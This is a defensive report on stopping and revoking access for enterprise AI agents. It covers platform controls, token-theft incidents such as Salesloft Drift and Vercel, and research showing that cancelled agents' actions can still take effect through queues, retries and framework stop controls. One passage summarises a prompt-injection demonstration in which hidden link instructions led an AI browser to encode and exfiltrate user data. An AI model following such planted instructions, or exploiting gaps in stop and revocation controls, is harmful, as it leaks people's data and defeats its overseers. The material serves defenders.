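Disabling the maker's account might not stop the agent either. Microsoft's instructions for maker-provided credentials don't cover this case, but based on how tokens work, the result probably depends on the connection. A connection that uses the maker's Entra tokens should fail once they expire, while one that holds an API key or password for an outside service may keep working.

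Other companies' products show how much the outcome can vary:

- On Zoho Creator, a no-code platform, deactivating a user revokes the connections to outside services that the user authorised, according to Zoho's *Deactivate users*. Apps that depend on those connections lose them.
- Okta ties API tokens to the administrator who created them. Okta's *Application Functionality Breaks When an Admin is Deactivated* warns that other people's applications can fail when that administrator leaves.
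- Atlassian refuses the API tokens of a deactivated account but does not revoke them, according to Atlassian's *Provide an option to decide if users should have their API tokens*. They might therefore work again if someone reactivates the account.
- On HubSpot, which stores sales and marketing records, an integration belongs to the whole company's account. A reply in an older forum thread, *OAuth 2.0 Access / Refresh Token*, explains that its tokens stay valid even after an administrator deletes the user who authorised it.

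HubSpot's approach usually suits customers, because an integration shouldn't break whenever someone changes jobs, but it is wrong for a security team that is counting on the deletion to stop an agent. A company can check how its own platform behaves by building a small agent from a test account, disabling the account and seeing which tools still work a few hours later.

### Quarantine and the ban on makers' credentials

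Copilot Studio has two controls that don't require the team to disable anyone's account, and quarantine is the more precise one. A quarantined agent is still visible, but Microsoft states that nobody can interact with it. Microsoft documents quarantine as an API operation, so the administrator needs a suitable access token, the agent's ID and the ID of its environment (the container in which a company keeps a group of agents and apps). It makes sense to prepare a script before an incident.

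The same interface reports whether an agent is in quarantine and when its status last changed. Responders should still try to use the agent to confirm that it is blocked. Microsoft warned in an earlier version of its instructions that the interface returned a success code for older "classic" chatbots even though they remained available. It now returns an error for them, so administrators at least know to find another way to block them.

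Microsoft doesn't say that quarantining an agent deletes its stored connections. If an attacker might have obtained the credentials those connections use, the team has to revoke the credentials separately.

The broader control bans maker-provided credentials. It became generally available on 25 August 2026 and is off by default, according to a copy of Microsoft's announcement published by itelio, an IT company. An administrator can turn it on for an environment or a group of environments, and it takes about a minute to take effect. Every tool of every agent in those environments then requires the current user to sign in.

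A background agent has no current user, so its tool calls fail under the ban. If the invoice agent starts whenever an email arrives and uses its maker's connections, the ban would stop it from reaching the accounting system. The ban would also stop every other background agent in the environment, and users of the remaining agents would have to sign in again. It is therefore useful in an emergency mainly if the team can't tell which agent is responsible, or if the company keeps its riskier agents in a separate environment. Microsoft mentions the new sign-in prompt only for new conversations, so any that were already open are worth checking.

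Administrators can also give an agent a new owner, an option Microsoft introduced for shared Copilot Studio agents in late 2025 (Microsoft, 2025). The previous owner loses all access to the agent, which helps if that person is the problem. But Microsoft mentions only editing rights and uploaded files when it describes the transfer, and does not say that the agent's connections switch to the new owner's credentials. An administrator who reassigns an agent should check each connection and replace any that still depend on the previous owner.

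### Agent accounts in Salesforce Agentforce

Agentforce, Salesforce's agent platform, relies less on the maker. According to Salesforce (2025), an agent that serves customers, for example by answering questions on a website, acts through an "agent user", an account with its own profile and permissions. An agent that helps employees inside Salesforce acts as whichever employee is logged in.

The agent user has no password, and nobody can log in as it, according to Salesforce's *org create agent-user*. Only administrators can change it. A security team can therefore act on this account without locking a person out, but it should first check that no other agent uses the account.

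Deactivating the agent user probably stops new conversations. Salesforce's *Troubleshoot Agentforce DX Issues* tells developers to check that the agent has an active agent user if a test session won't start. This evidence is indirect because it concerns test sessions, and it doesn't show what happens to customer conversations that are already open. Administrators can also deactivate the agent itself, which makes it unavailable to users, according to Salesforce's *agent deactivate*.

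A more limited option is to change the agent user's permissions. If a support agent starts issuing refunds that nobody approved, the administrator could remove its permission to create refunds but let it keep looking up orders, so customers could still ask it where their parcels are.

This doesn't work as well for employee agents, because they have no permissions of their own. Disabling one employee's account stops the agent only for that employee, so the administrator has to deactivate the agent to stop it for everyone. The same goes for outside agents that connect to Salesforce through the Model Context Protocol. Salesforce runs all their calls as the signed-in user, with the same permissions that user has in the browser, so reducing those permissions limits the person as well as the agent.

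The table compares the likely effects on the two platforms. Entries containing "should" or "may" are inferences from how the credentials work, so a customer ought to test them.

| What the administrator disables | Copilot Studio | Agentforce |
|---|---|---|
| The maker's account | Entra connections that use the maker's credentials should fail when their tokens expire; API keys and outside passwords may keep working | Should make no difference to a customer-facing agent, which acts as the agent user |
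| The agent's own account | Stops new tokens for the agent itself; connections with the maker's credentials may keep working | New conversations with a customer-facing agent should fail; employee agents have no such account |
| One connection to an outside service | The tool that uses it should fail while others continue | Actions that need that service should fail while work inside Salesforce continues |
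| The agent | Quarantine prevents anyone from using it | Deactivation makes it unavailable to users |

### Connectors in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

Many companies buy business accounts for general assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which employees then link to mail, files and calendars. The provider runs the assistant, and the links are the same kind of connectors that no-code platforms use. An administrator can try to cut off a connector at the assistant, at the employee's account or at the connected service.

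Removing an employee from the company's account with the assistant should stop that person from opening the assistant, but it may not delete the refresh tokens the assistant has stored. A task the employee scheduled to run every morning could still use them. When an administrator switches off the mail connector, the provider might delete the stored tokens, ask the mail service to revoke them, or simply stop using them. The settings page would look the same to the customer in each case.

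The customer can be more certain of cutting off access at the connected service. If ChatGPT or Claude reads mail in Microsoft 365, it is an application with a grant in the company's own directory. An administrator can remove one employee's grant or disable the application for everyone, whatever the assistant's provider does with its stored tokens. There are often many grants to remove, since each employee who links a mailbox creates one.

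If Google provides both Gemini and the customer's mailbox, there may be no outside application to disable, and the customer has to rely on Google's own settings. When Gemini connects to another company's service, that service should have a grant or key that its administrator can revoke.

A company can learn more about any of these products from a short test than from the settings page. It can link a test mailbox, schedule a task that reads it every few minutes, switch off the connector, and check the mailbox's log for further requests. It should then repeat the test twice, once disabling the employee's account instead of the connector and once removing the grant instead.

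### Removing access at the platform or at the service

When a customer deletes a connector on an agent platform, it is asking the platform to discard its copy of a credential. This can be the quickest way to stop an ordinary mistake, especially if the agent has a dozen connectors on one page. But the customer sees only that the connector has disappeared from the page. The customer can't inspect the vendor's backups or running processes, or tell whether the vendor asked the receiving service to revoke the token.

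Removing the grant at the receiving service disables every copy of the tokens issued under it, including stolen copies and those in the vendor's other systems. The removal may take time to take effect, but the customer can watch for it in the service's log, where the agent's requests should begin to fail.

Deleting an API key from the platform leaves the key valid. Anyone with a copy can use it for as long as the issuing service accepts it, so the customer has to delete it at that service.

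During an incident, the team should generally revoke the agent's access at the service first and then remove the connector from the platform. Removing the connector stops the agent from retrying and makes it less likely that a user will reconnect it with one click. The team should save the connector's details before removing it, including the account it used and the permissions it had, because the platform may delete them along with the connector.

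Sometimes the customer can act directly only on the platform. If the invoice agent uses the manufacturer's key for a supplier's ordering site where the manufacturer has no administration page, the manufacturer can delete the key from the platform at once and ask the supplier to cancel it. Until the supplier confirms the cancellation, the manufacturer should assume that the key still works.

### The theft of Salesloft Drift's tokens

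A large data theft in August 2025 showed why it matters where access is revoked. Drift is a chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential buyers. Its vendor, Salesloft, stored OAuth tokens that let Drift work with customers' Salesforce records, mailboxes and other services. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how attackers obtained such tokens and used them to copy customers' data. The attackers presented the tokens from their own software, not through Drift, so halting the chat agent would not have stopped them.

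The theft began as early as 8 August and continued until at least 18 August. The attackers exported large amounts of data, including support cases and user records, from many companies' Salesforce accounts. They then searched it for other credentials, such as Amazon access keys, passwords, and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage and analysis service. They deleted their query jobs, but Salesforce's logs were intact, so customers could still investigate.

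On 20 August, 12 days after the first known theft, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. Salesforce also removed Drift from its app marketplace. The two companies could act for every customer at once because Salesloft ran the application that held the tokens and Salesforce ran the service that accepted them. An individual customer could have revoked its own tokens earlier, but only if it had noticed the theft.

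At that point, Salesloft indicated that customers who had not linked Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. Larsen and colleagues corrected this on 28 August, reporting that the attackers had also stolen tokens for Drift Email and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens, disabled the link between Workspace and Drift, and told the affected administrators. All Drift customers now had to treat every token stored in or connected to the platform as potentially compromised.

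The 20 August revocation worked at Salesforce but had no effect on Google's tokens. A customer who took it as the end of the incident could have left other services exposed for another eight days. Larsen and colleagues advised customers to find every service connected to Drift and to revoke and replace the Drift-linked credentials in each one. Customers also had to replace any passwords or keys that the attackers might have found in the stolen records, such as an Amazon key that an employee had pasted into a support case, because revoking Drift's tokens would not disable them.

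This case involved stolen credentials. If an agent misbehaved instead, its vendor could halt it, and attackers probably wouldn't have copies of its tokens. But control over access would be divided in the same way. The vendor can revoke the tokens it holds if it cooperates with each receiving service, the receiving service can refuse them for all its customers, and a customer can remove access to its own account. Nobody could do all of this from one place, and the customer was the only party with a reason to check every service it had connected.

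### Contract terms

A customer needs some things from the vendor that no administration page provides, and these are best negotiated before an incident. There is also a legal reason to settle them early. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that it is foreseeable that an agent will exceed its instructions, so a responsible director could not authorise one without some means of limiting and revoking its authority. Their argument is not settled law, and they are proposing their own legal and technical system for this purpose. But they cite a Canadian case in which Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements and lost, so a company shouldn't expect to be able to blame a vendor's agent that it had no way to stop.

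The contract should name someone at the vendor who can be reached at any hour and has the authority to stop the agent and revoke its credentials, because an ordinary support desk may only be able to open a ticket. The vendor also needs a way to verify the caller, or an attacker could shut down the customer's agents with a phone call. If the agent serves many customers from the same resources, the customer and vendor should agree on how the vendor will cut off one customer without waiting for permission from the others.

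A time limit is only useful if the contract defines when it starts and ends. It could start when the vendor receives the request, and end when the agent has stopped and the vendor has revoked all the credentials it holds for the customer. Without those definitions, "response within 15 minutes" might only mean an email from the support desk. The length of the limit matters because an agent making 10 calls a minute can make 150 calls in 15 minutes and 2,400 in four hours.

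A separate time limit should apply to the vendor's warnings to customers. In the Drift case, customers could have started revoking access themselves as soon as they knew that tokens had been stolen. The vendor should have to report a suspected theft promptly, list every type of connection the theft might affect, and correct the list if the investigation finds more. Customers can then decide to revoke more than the vendor thinks necessary.

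OpenAI sensibly suggests that logs record at least who started the task, which agent carried it out, what each tool call did and where, which approvals it needed, and what changed as a result. The customer should also ask for an identifier for the credential used in each call, but not the credential itself, so that it can match the vendor's records with its own. The contract should state how long the vendor keeps the logs and how soon it will hand them over. Otherwise the vendor may delete them before anyone asks, or take weeks to find them.

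The customer should ask for more proof of revocation than a message that the vendor has "disabled the integration". In Liu and colleagues' experiment, a receiver acknowledged revocations that half of its system's gateways never got. A useful report would list each credential, the service that accepted it, when it was revoked and when it was last used successfully. It would also state whether any run was still active and whether other companies working for the vendor held copies of the credentials. The customer can check part of this against its own services' logs, but has to rely on the vendor for the rest.

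A small company may be unable to change a large vendor's standard contract, but it can still ask these questions before buying and time a test revocation during the trial period. If the answers are poor, the company can limit the agent to services where the company itself can revoke the agent's grants, and keep the agent away from payments.

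## Agents on employees' personal accounts

A company can't negotiate contract terms with a vendor it doesn't buy from. If a salesperson has linked a personal AI assistant to the work mailbox, the assistant's vendor has little reason to stop it or hand over its logs at the employer's request, and may be unable to verify that the request comes from the employer.

Some personal accounts look like company accounts. The salesperson could have signed up for a free or individual plan with the work address, and may sign in through the company's identity provider. The employer can't administer such an account, but it controls the mailbox and the sign-in.

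### How common personal accounts are

Most of the figures come from companies that sell tools for monitoring or controlling employees' use of AI and collected the data from their own customers. Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026) uses data from LayerX, a browser-security company that Akamai recently bought, and gives no sample size. Netskope, which sells cloud security, analysed anonymised data from its platform for October 2024 to October 2025. Cyberhaven's *2026 AI Adoption & Risk Report* (2026) covers hundreds of thousands of employees at 222 companies during 2025.

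The telecommunications company Verizon also publishes an annual data breach report, and National Law Review's *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (2026) quotes its latest figure. According to CyberSensus' *The Report That Keeps Moving the Same Direction*, that figure comes from browser data from another security company, Keep Aware.

| Source | What it counted | Share on personal accounts |
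|---|---|---|
| Akamai | AI conversations | 47% |
| Netskope | People who use generative AI | 47%, down from 78% a year earlier |
| Cyberhaven | Use of each service | ChatGPT 32%, Gemini 25%, Claude 58%, Perplexity 61% |
| Verizon, quoted in National Law Review | People who use AI services on company devices | 67% |

These percentages are hard to compare because some count people and others count activity. Someone who opens a personal account once a month adds as much to Netskope's figure as someone who uses one all day, but adds very little to Akamai's. Figures for the same service also differ. Akamai puts the share of ChatGPT conversations on personal accounts above 60%, about twice Cyberhaven's figure.

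Akamai also found that 14.4% of conversations under work addresses took place on personal plans. These make up about 8% of all conversations and bring the total outside the employer's administrative control to roughly 55%.

Verizon's report says that 45% of employees regularly use AI on company devices, "authorized or not". The press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), describes the same 45% as unapproved use, which would be much more worrying.

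These figures don't measure how many personal accounts have lasting access to company systems. An employee who asks a chatbot on a personal account to reword an email has given it some text but no way to fetch more. Assistants may be gaining that kind of access as they become more capable. In a later update, Cyberhaven (2026) reports that the number of people using desktop agent applications such as Claude Desktop and ChatGPT Desktop grew by 43.2% from January to June 2026.

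### Three routes into company data

The salesperson's assistant could get company data through a grant on the work account, a browser already signed in to work services, or files and keys the salesperson supplies.

| Route | Where the company can see it | What the company can revoke |
|---|---|---|
| Grant on the work account | The list of connected applications in Google Workspace or Microsoft Entra | One employee's grant, or the application's access to everyone's data |
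| Browser signed in to work services | Usually only on the device, because the services' logs show the employee | The employee's sessions and, on managed devices, the agent's browser or extension |
| Files and keys the employee supplied | Logs of downloads, sharing and key use, where these exist | Keys, passwords, shared links and forwarding rules |

One assistant may use all three. Revoking its mailbox grant achieves little if it also has an extension in the browser where the mailbox is open. The salesperson probably knows how the assistant was connected, so asking early can save a lot of time. Employees who expect to be punished for answering may leave something out.

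### Listing and blocking applications

The company's own directory records access grants for work mailboxes, so the company can revoke them without help from the vendor or the employee.

Google Workspace administrators can find these grants on the App access control page. According to Google's *Control which apps access Google Workspace data*, the page lists the applications that have accessed the company's Google data, with the number of users and the services each one requested. Details typically appear 24 to 48 hours after a user authorises an application, so a newly linked assistant may not be listed yet. The administrator can still look it up by name or client ID (Google's identifier for the application) and block it.

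Administrators can give each application one of four access levels:

- **Trusted:** it can use all Google services.
- **Limited:** it can use only the services that the company hasn't restricted.
- **Specific Google data:** it can request only the permissions that the administrator lists.
- **Blocked:** it can't use any Google data.

The level can apply to the whole company or to an organisational unit, such as the sales department. A unit that has its own setting keeps it when the company-wide level changes. So if somebody has marked the assistant as Trusted for the sales department, blocking it for the whole company would not remove the salesperson's access. The responder should check the setting for each unit.

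Revoking the assistant's token without blocking the application is only temporary. 1Password's *Block third-party apps in Google Workspace* warns that a user can grant access again after an administrator revokes a token through 1Password's management tool. To prevent this, the administrator has to block the application in Google's console.

Google also lets administrators restrict a whole service. If an administrator sets Gmail to "Restricted", Google revokes the tokens of applications that the company hasn't approved for Gmail, and those applications stop working. This helps when the team knows that a private agent is reading mail but can't tell which one. It also disconnects every other unapproved application that uses Gmail, so a team that has a few minutes should first download the list of applications and approve the ones the business needs. The list can take 48 hours to show that a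 token has been revoked, so the mail logs are a better place to check whether access has ended.

When the first employee consents to an outside application, Entra adds an entry for it to the list of enterprise applications. An administrator can block the application by turning off sign-in for that entry, after which Entra issues it no new tokens for anyone in the company. Deleting the entry is less reliable because the next employee who consents may create it again. If another company has published the ID of a dangerous application, an administrator can create an entry for it and turn off sign-in before any employee tries to use it.

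Blocking an application in Entra leaves the employees' grants on record, so they could take effect again if somebody unblocks it. The admin center shows the permissions that individual users have granted, but the administrator has to remove them with PowerShell (Microsoft's command-line tool) or Microsoft Graph. It is best to block the application first, so that nobody can renew a grant during the cleanup.

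A block affects everyone who uses the application. If forty colleagues use the same assistant without trouble, the team might remove only the salesperson's grant and accept the risk that the salesperson will reconnect the assistant. In Google Workspace, the team could instead block the application only for an organizational unit that contains the salesperson.

### Requiring approval for new grants

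By default, Google Workspace users can link any third-party application that the company hasn't configured, and the application can request data from any unrestricted service. Administrators can instead limit these applications to the name, email address and profile picture needed for "Sign in with Google", or block them. A change to this setting can take up to 24 hours to take effect.

If the administrator allows requests, employees can then ask for access, and each request appears in a review list. A decision applies to everyone in the organisational unit, not just the person who asked. Google accepts requests only for applications that have no setting yet. If an approved application later needs access to another service, the user is blocked and has to contact an administrator some other way.

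Entra administrators can also turn off user consent, or limit it to applications from verified publishers that request low-risk permissions. Employees can send other requests to a reviewer. Approval normally covers the whole organisation, so approving one salesperson's request can let an application act for any employee who uses it. Changing these settings affects only future grants, so a team that turns off consent during an incident still has to remove the existing ones.

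Turning off consent altogether creates a lot of work, because employees also link scheduling tools, document-signing services and project trackers, and somebody has to review each one. If a company gets requests for 300 different applications a year and spends two hours on each, reviews take 600 hours, or about a third of one person's working time. Reviewers with a long queue may start approving whatever looks familiar.

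The more serious drawback is that employees may choose a route that is harder to detect. A salesperson who can't link an assistant to the mailbox can install a browser extension that reads the open page, or forward the mail to a private address. The company could have listed and revoked the assistant's grant, but it may never find these workarounds.

A better compromise for most companies is to require approval for access to mail, files and chat, but not for basic sign-in. Google supports this by letting administrators restrict only high-risk permissions, such as sending mail or reading a whole Drive. Unapproved applications can still open individual Drive files that the user selects. An agent limited to a few files can do much less harm than one with access to the salesperson's entire Drive.

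### Vercel and Context.ai

In April 2026, the web-hosting company Vercel disclosed a breach that began with a grant of this kind. Context.ai, a small AI company, released AI Office Suite for individual consumers in June 2025, according to its *Security Update* (2026). The suite's agents made presentations, documents and spreadsheets, and could act in other applications that the user linked.

Vercel was not a Context.ai customer. But at least one Vercel employee had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, which Vercel's Google Workspace settings appear to have permitted. The two companies' statements give this sequence:

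1. In March 2026, Context.ai discovered an intruder in its Amazon cloud environment. It hired CrowdStrike to investigate, informed one customer that it had identified as affected, and shut down the environment and the consumer product.
2. Before the shutdown, the intruder had probably stolen OAuth tokens belonging to some of the consumer users. Context.ai learned this only in April, partly from information that Vercel provided.
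3. The intruder appears to have used one of those tokens to enter Vercel's Google Workspace. Vercel (2026) says the attacker took over the employee's Workspace account, and through it the employee's Vercel account.
4. From there, the attacker got into Vercel's systems and read some customers' environment variables. These are settings that a program reads when it runs, and they often contain API keys and passwords. The attacker could decrypt the ones that customers had not marked as "sensitive".
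5. On 19 April, Vercel disclosed the breach and published the client ID of Context.ai's application, so that other companies could check for it. It warned that the compromise might affect hundreds of users at many organisations.
6. By 23 April, a wider search had found a small number of additional compromised accounts. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October.

Context.ai closed its whole product, which is about the most a vendor can do to stop its agents, but this could not cancel tokens that the attacker had already copied. Vercel could have removed the grant at any time if its security team had known that it existed and was dangerous. Context.ai's warning in March went to a customer, and a company whose employee signed up independently doesn't appear on a vendor's customer list.

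Once the attacker had taken over the employee's accounts, removing the grant would no longer have been enough. Vercel would also have had to end the sessions and secure both accounts, and its customers would have had to replace any exposed keys. Vercel warned customers that deleting their projects or accounts would not make stolen keys harmless.

Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) first dated the original compromise to June 2024, which implied that the attacker had gone unnoticed for 22 months. A correction on 21 April moved the date to February 2026, shortening that period to about two months. The new date comes from the security company Hudson Rock, which found that password-stealing software had infected a Context.ai employee's computer that month. Hudson Rock raised the infection as a possible cause of the breach, according to The Hacker News (2026). Context.ai doesn't mention it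 in its own statement.

The Hacker News also reports a competing explanation from OX Security, in which the attack started when the Vercel employee installed Context.ai's browser extension and signed in with a work account. The companies' statements describe a stolen token and do not mention the extension. The extension matters for containment either way, because it had a separate client ID with permission to read users' Drive files. An administrator who blocked only the ID in Vercel's bulletin would have missed it. Both IDs start with the same number, which identifies the developer's project at Google, so searching the downloaded application list for that number would have found both.

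Old grants can also be difficult to investigate. Trend Micro notes that many Google Workspace plans keep OAuth logs for only six months by default. If an employee linked AI Office Suite soon after its release, the record of the grant might have been deleted before anyone at Vercel looked for it.

### Agents in a signed-in browser

An AI browser, or an AI extension in an ordinary browser, can read and click on pages where the employee has already signed in, so it doesn't need a grant. When an agent in a salesperson's browser opens the customer database, the browser sends the salesperson's session tokens, stored as cookies, from the usual device and network address. The database's log attributes the agent's actions to the salesperson, and the agent doesn't appear in the list of connected applications.

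Akamai found AI extensions in the browsers of 17.7% of users at companies with 1,000 to 2,500 employees, and 9.5% at larger ones. About 73% of the extensions requested permissions that Akamai rated high or critical. AI extensions also requested access to cookies more often than extensions in general (18% compared with 7%). An extension with that access may be able to copy a session for use on another computer.

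An agent can cause harm without being malicious. Akamai describes a 2025 demonstration in which LayerX researchers hid instructions in a link for Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. When the user clicked the link, the browser's agent collected sensitive information, encoded it so that security checks wouldn't recognise it, and sent it to an outside server.

The company can end the salesperson's sessions, but this signs out both the salesperson and the agent because they use the same cookies. Depending on the service, the salesperson may also have to sign in again on a phone and other computers, and could lose unsaved work.

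The agent also regains access as soon as the salesperson signs in again, so the team should remove the extension or block the AI browser before ending the sessions. On a company laptop, administrators can normally do this through their device-management software. On a private laptop, they have to ask the employee to do it or refuse sign-ins from all devices that the company doesn't manage. Refusing those sign-ins also prevents employees from checking their work mail on their own computers.

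Ending the session works better against someone who has copied the cookies, because it invalidates the copies and the thief can't sign in again without the employee's password or another credential.

Some agents use a browser in the vendor's cloud, where the employee signs in to work services. The agent then has its own session, probably from an unfamiliar network address. If the service lists sessions separately, an administrator may be able to end the agent's session without interrupting the employee. If the service can only sign the user out everywhere, the employee is interrupted too.

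### Files, keys and forwarded mail

Employees can also give an agent company data directly. The salesperson might upload a price list, paste an API key into the assistant's settings, share a work folder with a private email address, or automatically forward work mail to a private mailbox the assistant reads.

The company can delete the API key at the service that issued it, remove the private address from the folder's sharing list and switch off the forwarding rule. The assistant then gets nothing new through those channels, but the company can't take back the price list.

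A key may spread further than the employee intended. According to Akamai, LayerX researchers found in 2026 that a malicious extension for Cursor, an AI coding assistant, could read API keys and session tokens from a database on the user's computer. The team should therefore replace every key that the employee supplied, even if the logs show misuse of only one.

### Network rules that admit only company accounts

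A company may want employees to use its ChatGPT subscription but not their private accounts. Blocking the website would block both kinds of account. Some AI providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, offer business customers a control usually called tenant restrictions. Employees' web traffic passes through a company proxy, a server that decrypts it and adds a line naming the organisation whose accounts are allowed. The AI service reads this line and refuses other accounts.

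The rule should identify the company's subscription, not just its email domain. A rule based only on the domain would admit employees who use their work address on a personal plan, which Akamai found in 14.4% of work-address conversations.

Tenant restrictions also work only if the AI provider supports them. If a small vendor doesn't, the company can only allow or block the whole service. Netskope says that 90% of organisations block at least some AI applications and the average organisation actively blocks ten. Netskope tracks more than 1,600 AI applications, so a list of forbidden ones will always have gaps.

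The rules fail on unmanaged devices because the proxy can't inspect their traffic. A salesperson's phone on a mobile network connects directly to the AI service. Even if the phone uses the office network, the proxy can't decrypt its traffic unless the phone trusts the company's certificate, which IT departments normally install only on devices they manage.

A network rule also doesn't cancel a grant that already exists. Once the salesperson has linked the mailbox, the assistant's servers contact the mail service without going through the office network. If the company then blocks the assistant's website, the salesperson can't open it at work, but the assistant can keep reading the mail. The team has to remove the grant too.

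### What stays beyond the company's reach

After the company revokes all this access, the vendor may still have copies of the mail and files the assistant read. They could be in the conversation history, in notes the assistant keeps about its user, or in backups. Akamai points out that employers may be unable to enforce rules on retention and deletion for personal subscriptions. The company can ask the salesperson to export the history for the investigation and then delete it, but the company can't check what the vendor keeps.

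The order of these steps matters if the salesperson signs in to the assistant with a work account, because blocking the application in Google Workspace could also prevent them from signing in to retrieve or delete anything. The administrator can instead choose "Specific Google data" and allow only the permissions needed for sign-in. The assistant should then lose access to the mailbox, while the salesperson can still sign in to the assistant.

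If the account belongs to the salesperson, the company can't close it. The vendor would probably want the salesperson's consent or a court order before closing it or disclosing its contents. If the salesperson leaves for a competitor, they keep the account, possibly with the customer list still in its history.

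## What can still happen after access is revoked

An employer that cuts off a personal assistant can't get back the mail the assistant has already read. Actions an agent has already started can be just as hard to stop. Suppose the invoice agent schedules forty payments for six o'clock, and the security team revokes its access at four. Even if the exposure window is over by six and no service accepts the agent's credentials, the accounting system may still make all forty payments, because it checked the agent's permission when it accepted the schedule and doesn't check again.

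### A cancelled task that still takes effect

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, give an example in which a team seems to have done everything necessary:

1. An agent uses a remote worker, a separate program that also serves other agents. It leaves a message for the worker in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside provider.
2. The team cancels the agent's task and gets a reply that the cancellation succeeded.
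3. The team revokes the token that started the task.
4. The team sees that the agent's process has ended.
5. The worker picks up the message and completes the reservation.

The reservation may still go through even though the team saw the task service accept the cancellation, the issuer stop honouring the token, and the local program end. The queue had accepted the message before any of this happened, and the provider may not check the original token again when the worker completes the reservation.

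Zhu and Wang call anything that can preserve or exercise an agent's authority in this way a carrier. The table lists the main kinds.

| Carrier | Why it can outlast the agent's token |
|---|---|
| Queued message | Another program picks it up and acts with its own access |
| Scheduled job | The scheduler starts it at the set time, often under a service account |
| Webhook, an automatic call from one service to another when something happens | The sending service makes the call without the agent |
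| Reservation or prepared transaction | The provider may have checked permission only at the start |
| Automatic retry | The software repeats a failed request, sometimes hours later |
| Task handed to another agent | That agent may have its own credentials |
| Credential created before the revocation | The issuer may treat it as separate from the one the team revoked |

A backlog can make these effects last much longer than the agent's access. Suppose the invoice agent submits 10 payments a minute, the accounting system processes 2 a minute, and the team takes 30 minutes to detect the problem and revoke access. By then, the system has made 60 payments and has 240 waiting. Unless someone clears the queue, the system will keep making payments for another two hours.

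### Late effects in widely used software

In *When Does Authorization End?*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) produced such effects in software that many companies run. In each trial, he held back a piece of work that the software had already authorised, removed the authority or cleared the queue, waited for the software to report success, and then released the work.

The simplest example of the problem came from Kubernetes, which manages programs across groups of machines. Santos-Grueiro paused a request to create a configuration record just after Kubernetes had approved it, then deleted the only permission that allowed it. Kubernetes rejected a new request of the same kind but still completed the paused one in all 30 trials. When he added a second permission check later in the process, Kubernetes completed none of the requests whose permission had been deleted and all 30 requests that still had permission.

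In trials of the messaging system NATS, the counters correctly showed no stored or pending messages after a queue was emptied. But they cover only messages that NATS itself holds. NATS had already handed one message to an application, which then published the result in all 30 trials. The remedy was to wait for the application to finish before reporting that the queue was clear.

In Kafka, which passes streams of records between programs, an old request still wrote its record in all ten trials after an administrator had successfully deleted the access rule. One server hadn't applied the change yet. Once every server had applied it, Kafka refused new requests, but a request that had already passed the permission check could still write. Santos-Grueiro then built a gate that refuses new requests under the old permission and reports success only after the earlier ones have finished. With the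 gate, no forbidden write got through in ten trials. In a small test installation, the full version of the gate reduced throughput by 15% to 19%.

He stalled the work deliberately, so these results show what can happen but not how often. Most requests finish in a fraction of a second. The risk is greater with work that normally waits, such as overnight payment runs.

His analysis separates three claims that people often combine in the word "revoked": the service accepts no new requests under the old permission, the service has ensured that earlier requests can't cause an effect the company would reject, and all work has stopped. A security team normally needs the first two and can let harmless work continue.

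An agent that checks its own permission before it acts can still cause a change after its access is revoked. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026), an earlier paper by Santos-Grueiro, points out that the revocation may come after the agent's last check, so the service has to check again when it makes the change.

### Stop controls that leave tools running

A vendor that agrees to halt an agent may have the same difficulty inside the runtime. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested the stop controls of six open-source frameworks for building agents: LangGraph and its JavaScript version, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. Khan wrote small test programs without a language model, so that any failure would come from the framework, and recorded exactly when each action took effect.

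In all six frameworks, he found at least one set-up in which a tool's action took effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. In the five Python frameworks, this happened when the tool ran on a separate thread, which Python can't simply interrupt. Tools written in a different style stopped cleanly in the three Python frameworks where he tested them. An operator who presses "cancel" therefore needs to know how each tool was programmed.

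Time limits varied more. In three frameworks, an action took effect after the reported timeout. CrewAI reported the timeout only after the work had finished. OpenAI's SDK did not allow a time limit on a tool it couldn't interrupt, which avoids a misleading timeout report.

Khan also tested approval steps, which pause an agent until a person accepts or rejects an action. In all five frameworks that have an approval step before the action, the pause held back one branch of the work while another branch, started in the same step, went ahead. For example, if an agent tried to look up a customer, issue a refund and delete an account at once, pausing the refund might not stop the deletion. Live models triggered this fault in 215 of 1,200 runs on tasks Khan designed to make it possible. On more ordinary customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time and the fault didn't appear.

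Restarting an agent after a false alarm can repeat actions it has already taken. When Khan resumed a paused run in either version of LangGraph, the framework repeated the current step from the beginning, including any action before the pause, so a payment could go out twice. Three other frameworks kept track of completed work and didn't repeat it.

Khan's remedy is a separate gate that every action must pass through before it reaches the outside world. It blocked all the violations he had measured and added about a millisecond to each change. But someone has to route every action through the gate, and a customer can't do that inside a vendor's cloud. Khan didn't test hosted commercial platforms because outsiders can't instrument them. Vendors that build on these frameworks may have inherited the faults or fixed them, and their customers have no easy way to find out.

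### A test for whether revoked authority can still act

Zhu and Wang propose a procedure for deciding when a team can safely call an agent's authority finished. The C0 to C5 stages described earlier concern calls through known gateways, whereas this procedure also traces the work those calls left behind. It applies to one source of authority at a time, such as the finance department's permission for the invoice agent:

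1. **Cut.** The issuer retires the current version of the authority, so that nobody can create new permissions from it. It also fixes the list of services, and of channels between them, that the authority could have reached.
2. **Fence.** Each service that can carry out an action installs a barrier and refuses anything that arrives later under the retired version.
3. **Account for the carriers.** Each service lists the queued messages, jobs, reservations and credentials that depended on the authority. For each one, it shows that the item has ended, that it can no longer cause an effect, or that it now runs under a different valid authority. If the service accepted an action before its fence was in place, it issues a receipt.
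4. **Match the handovers.** Every message that one service sent to another must have exactly one outcome: accepted, rejected or expired. Otherwise two services could both truthfully report that they have nothing left to do while a message is travelling between them.

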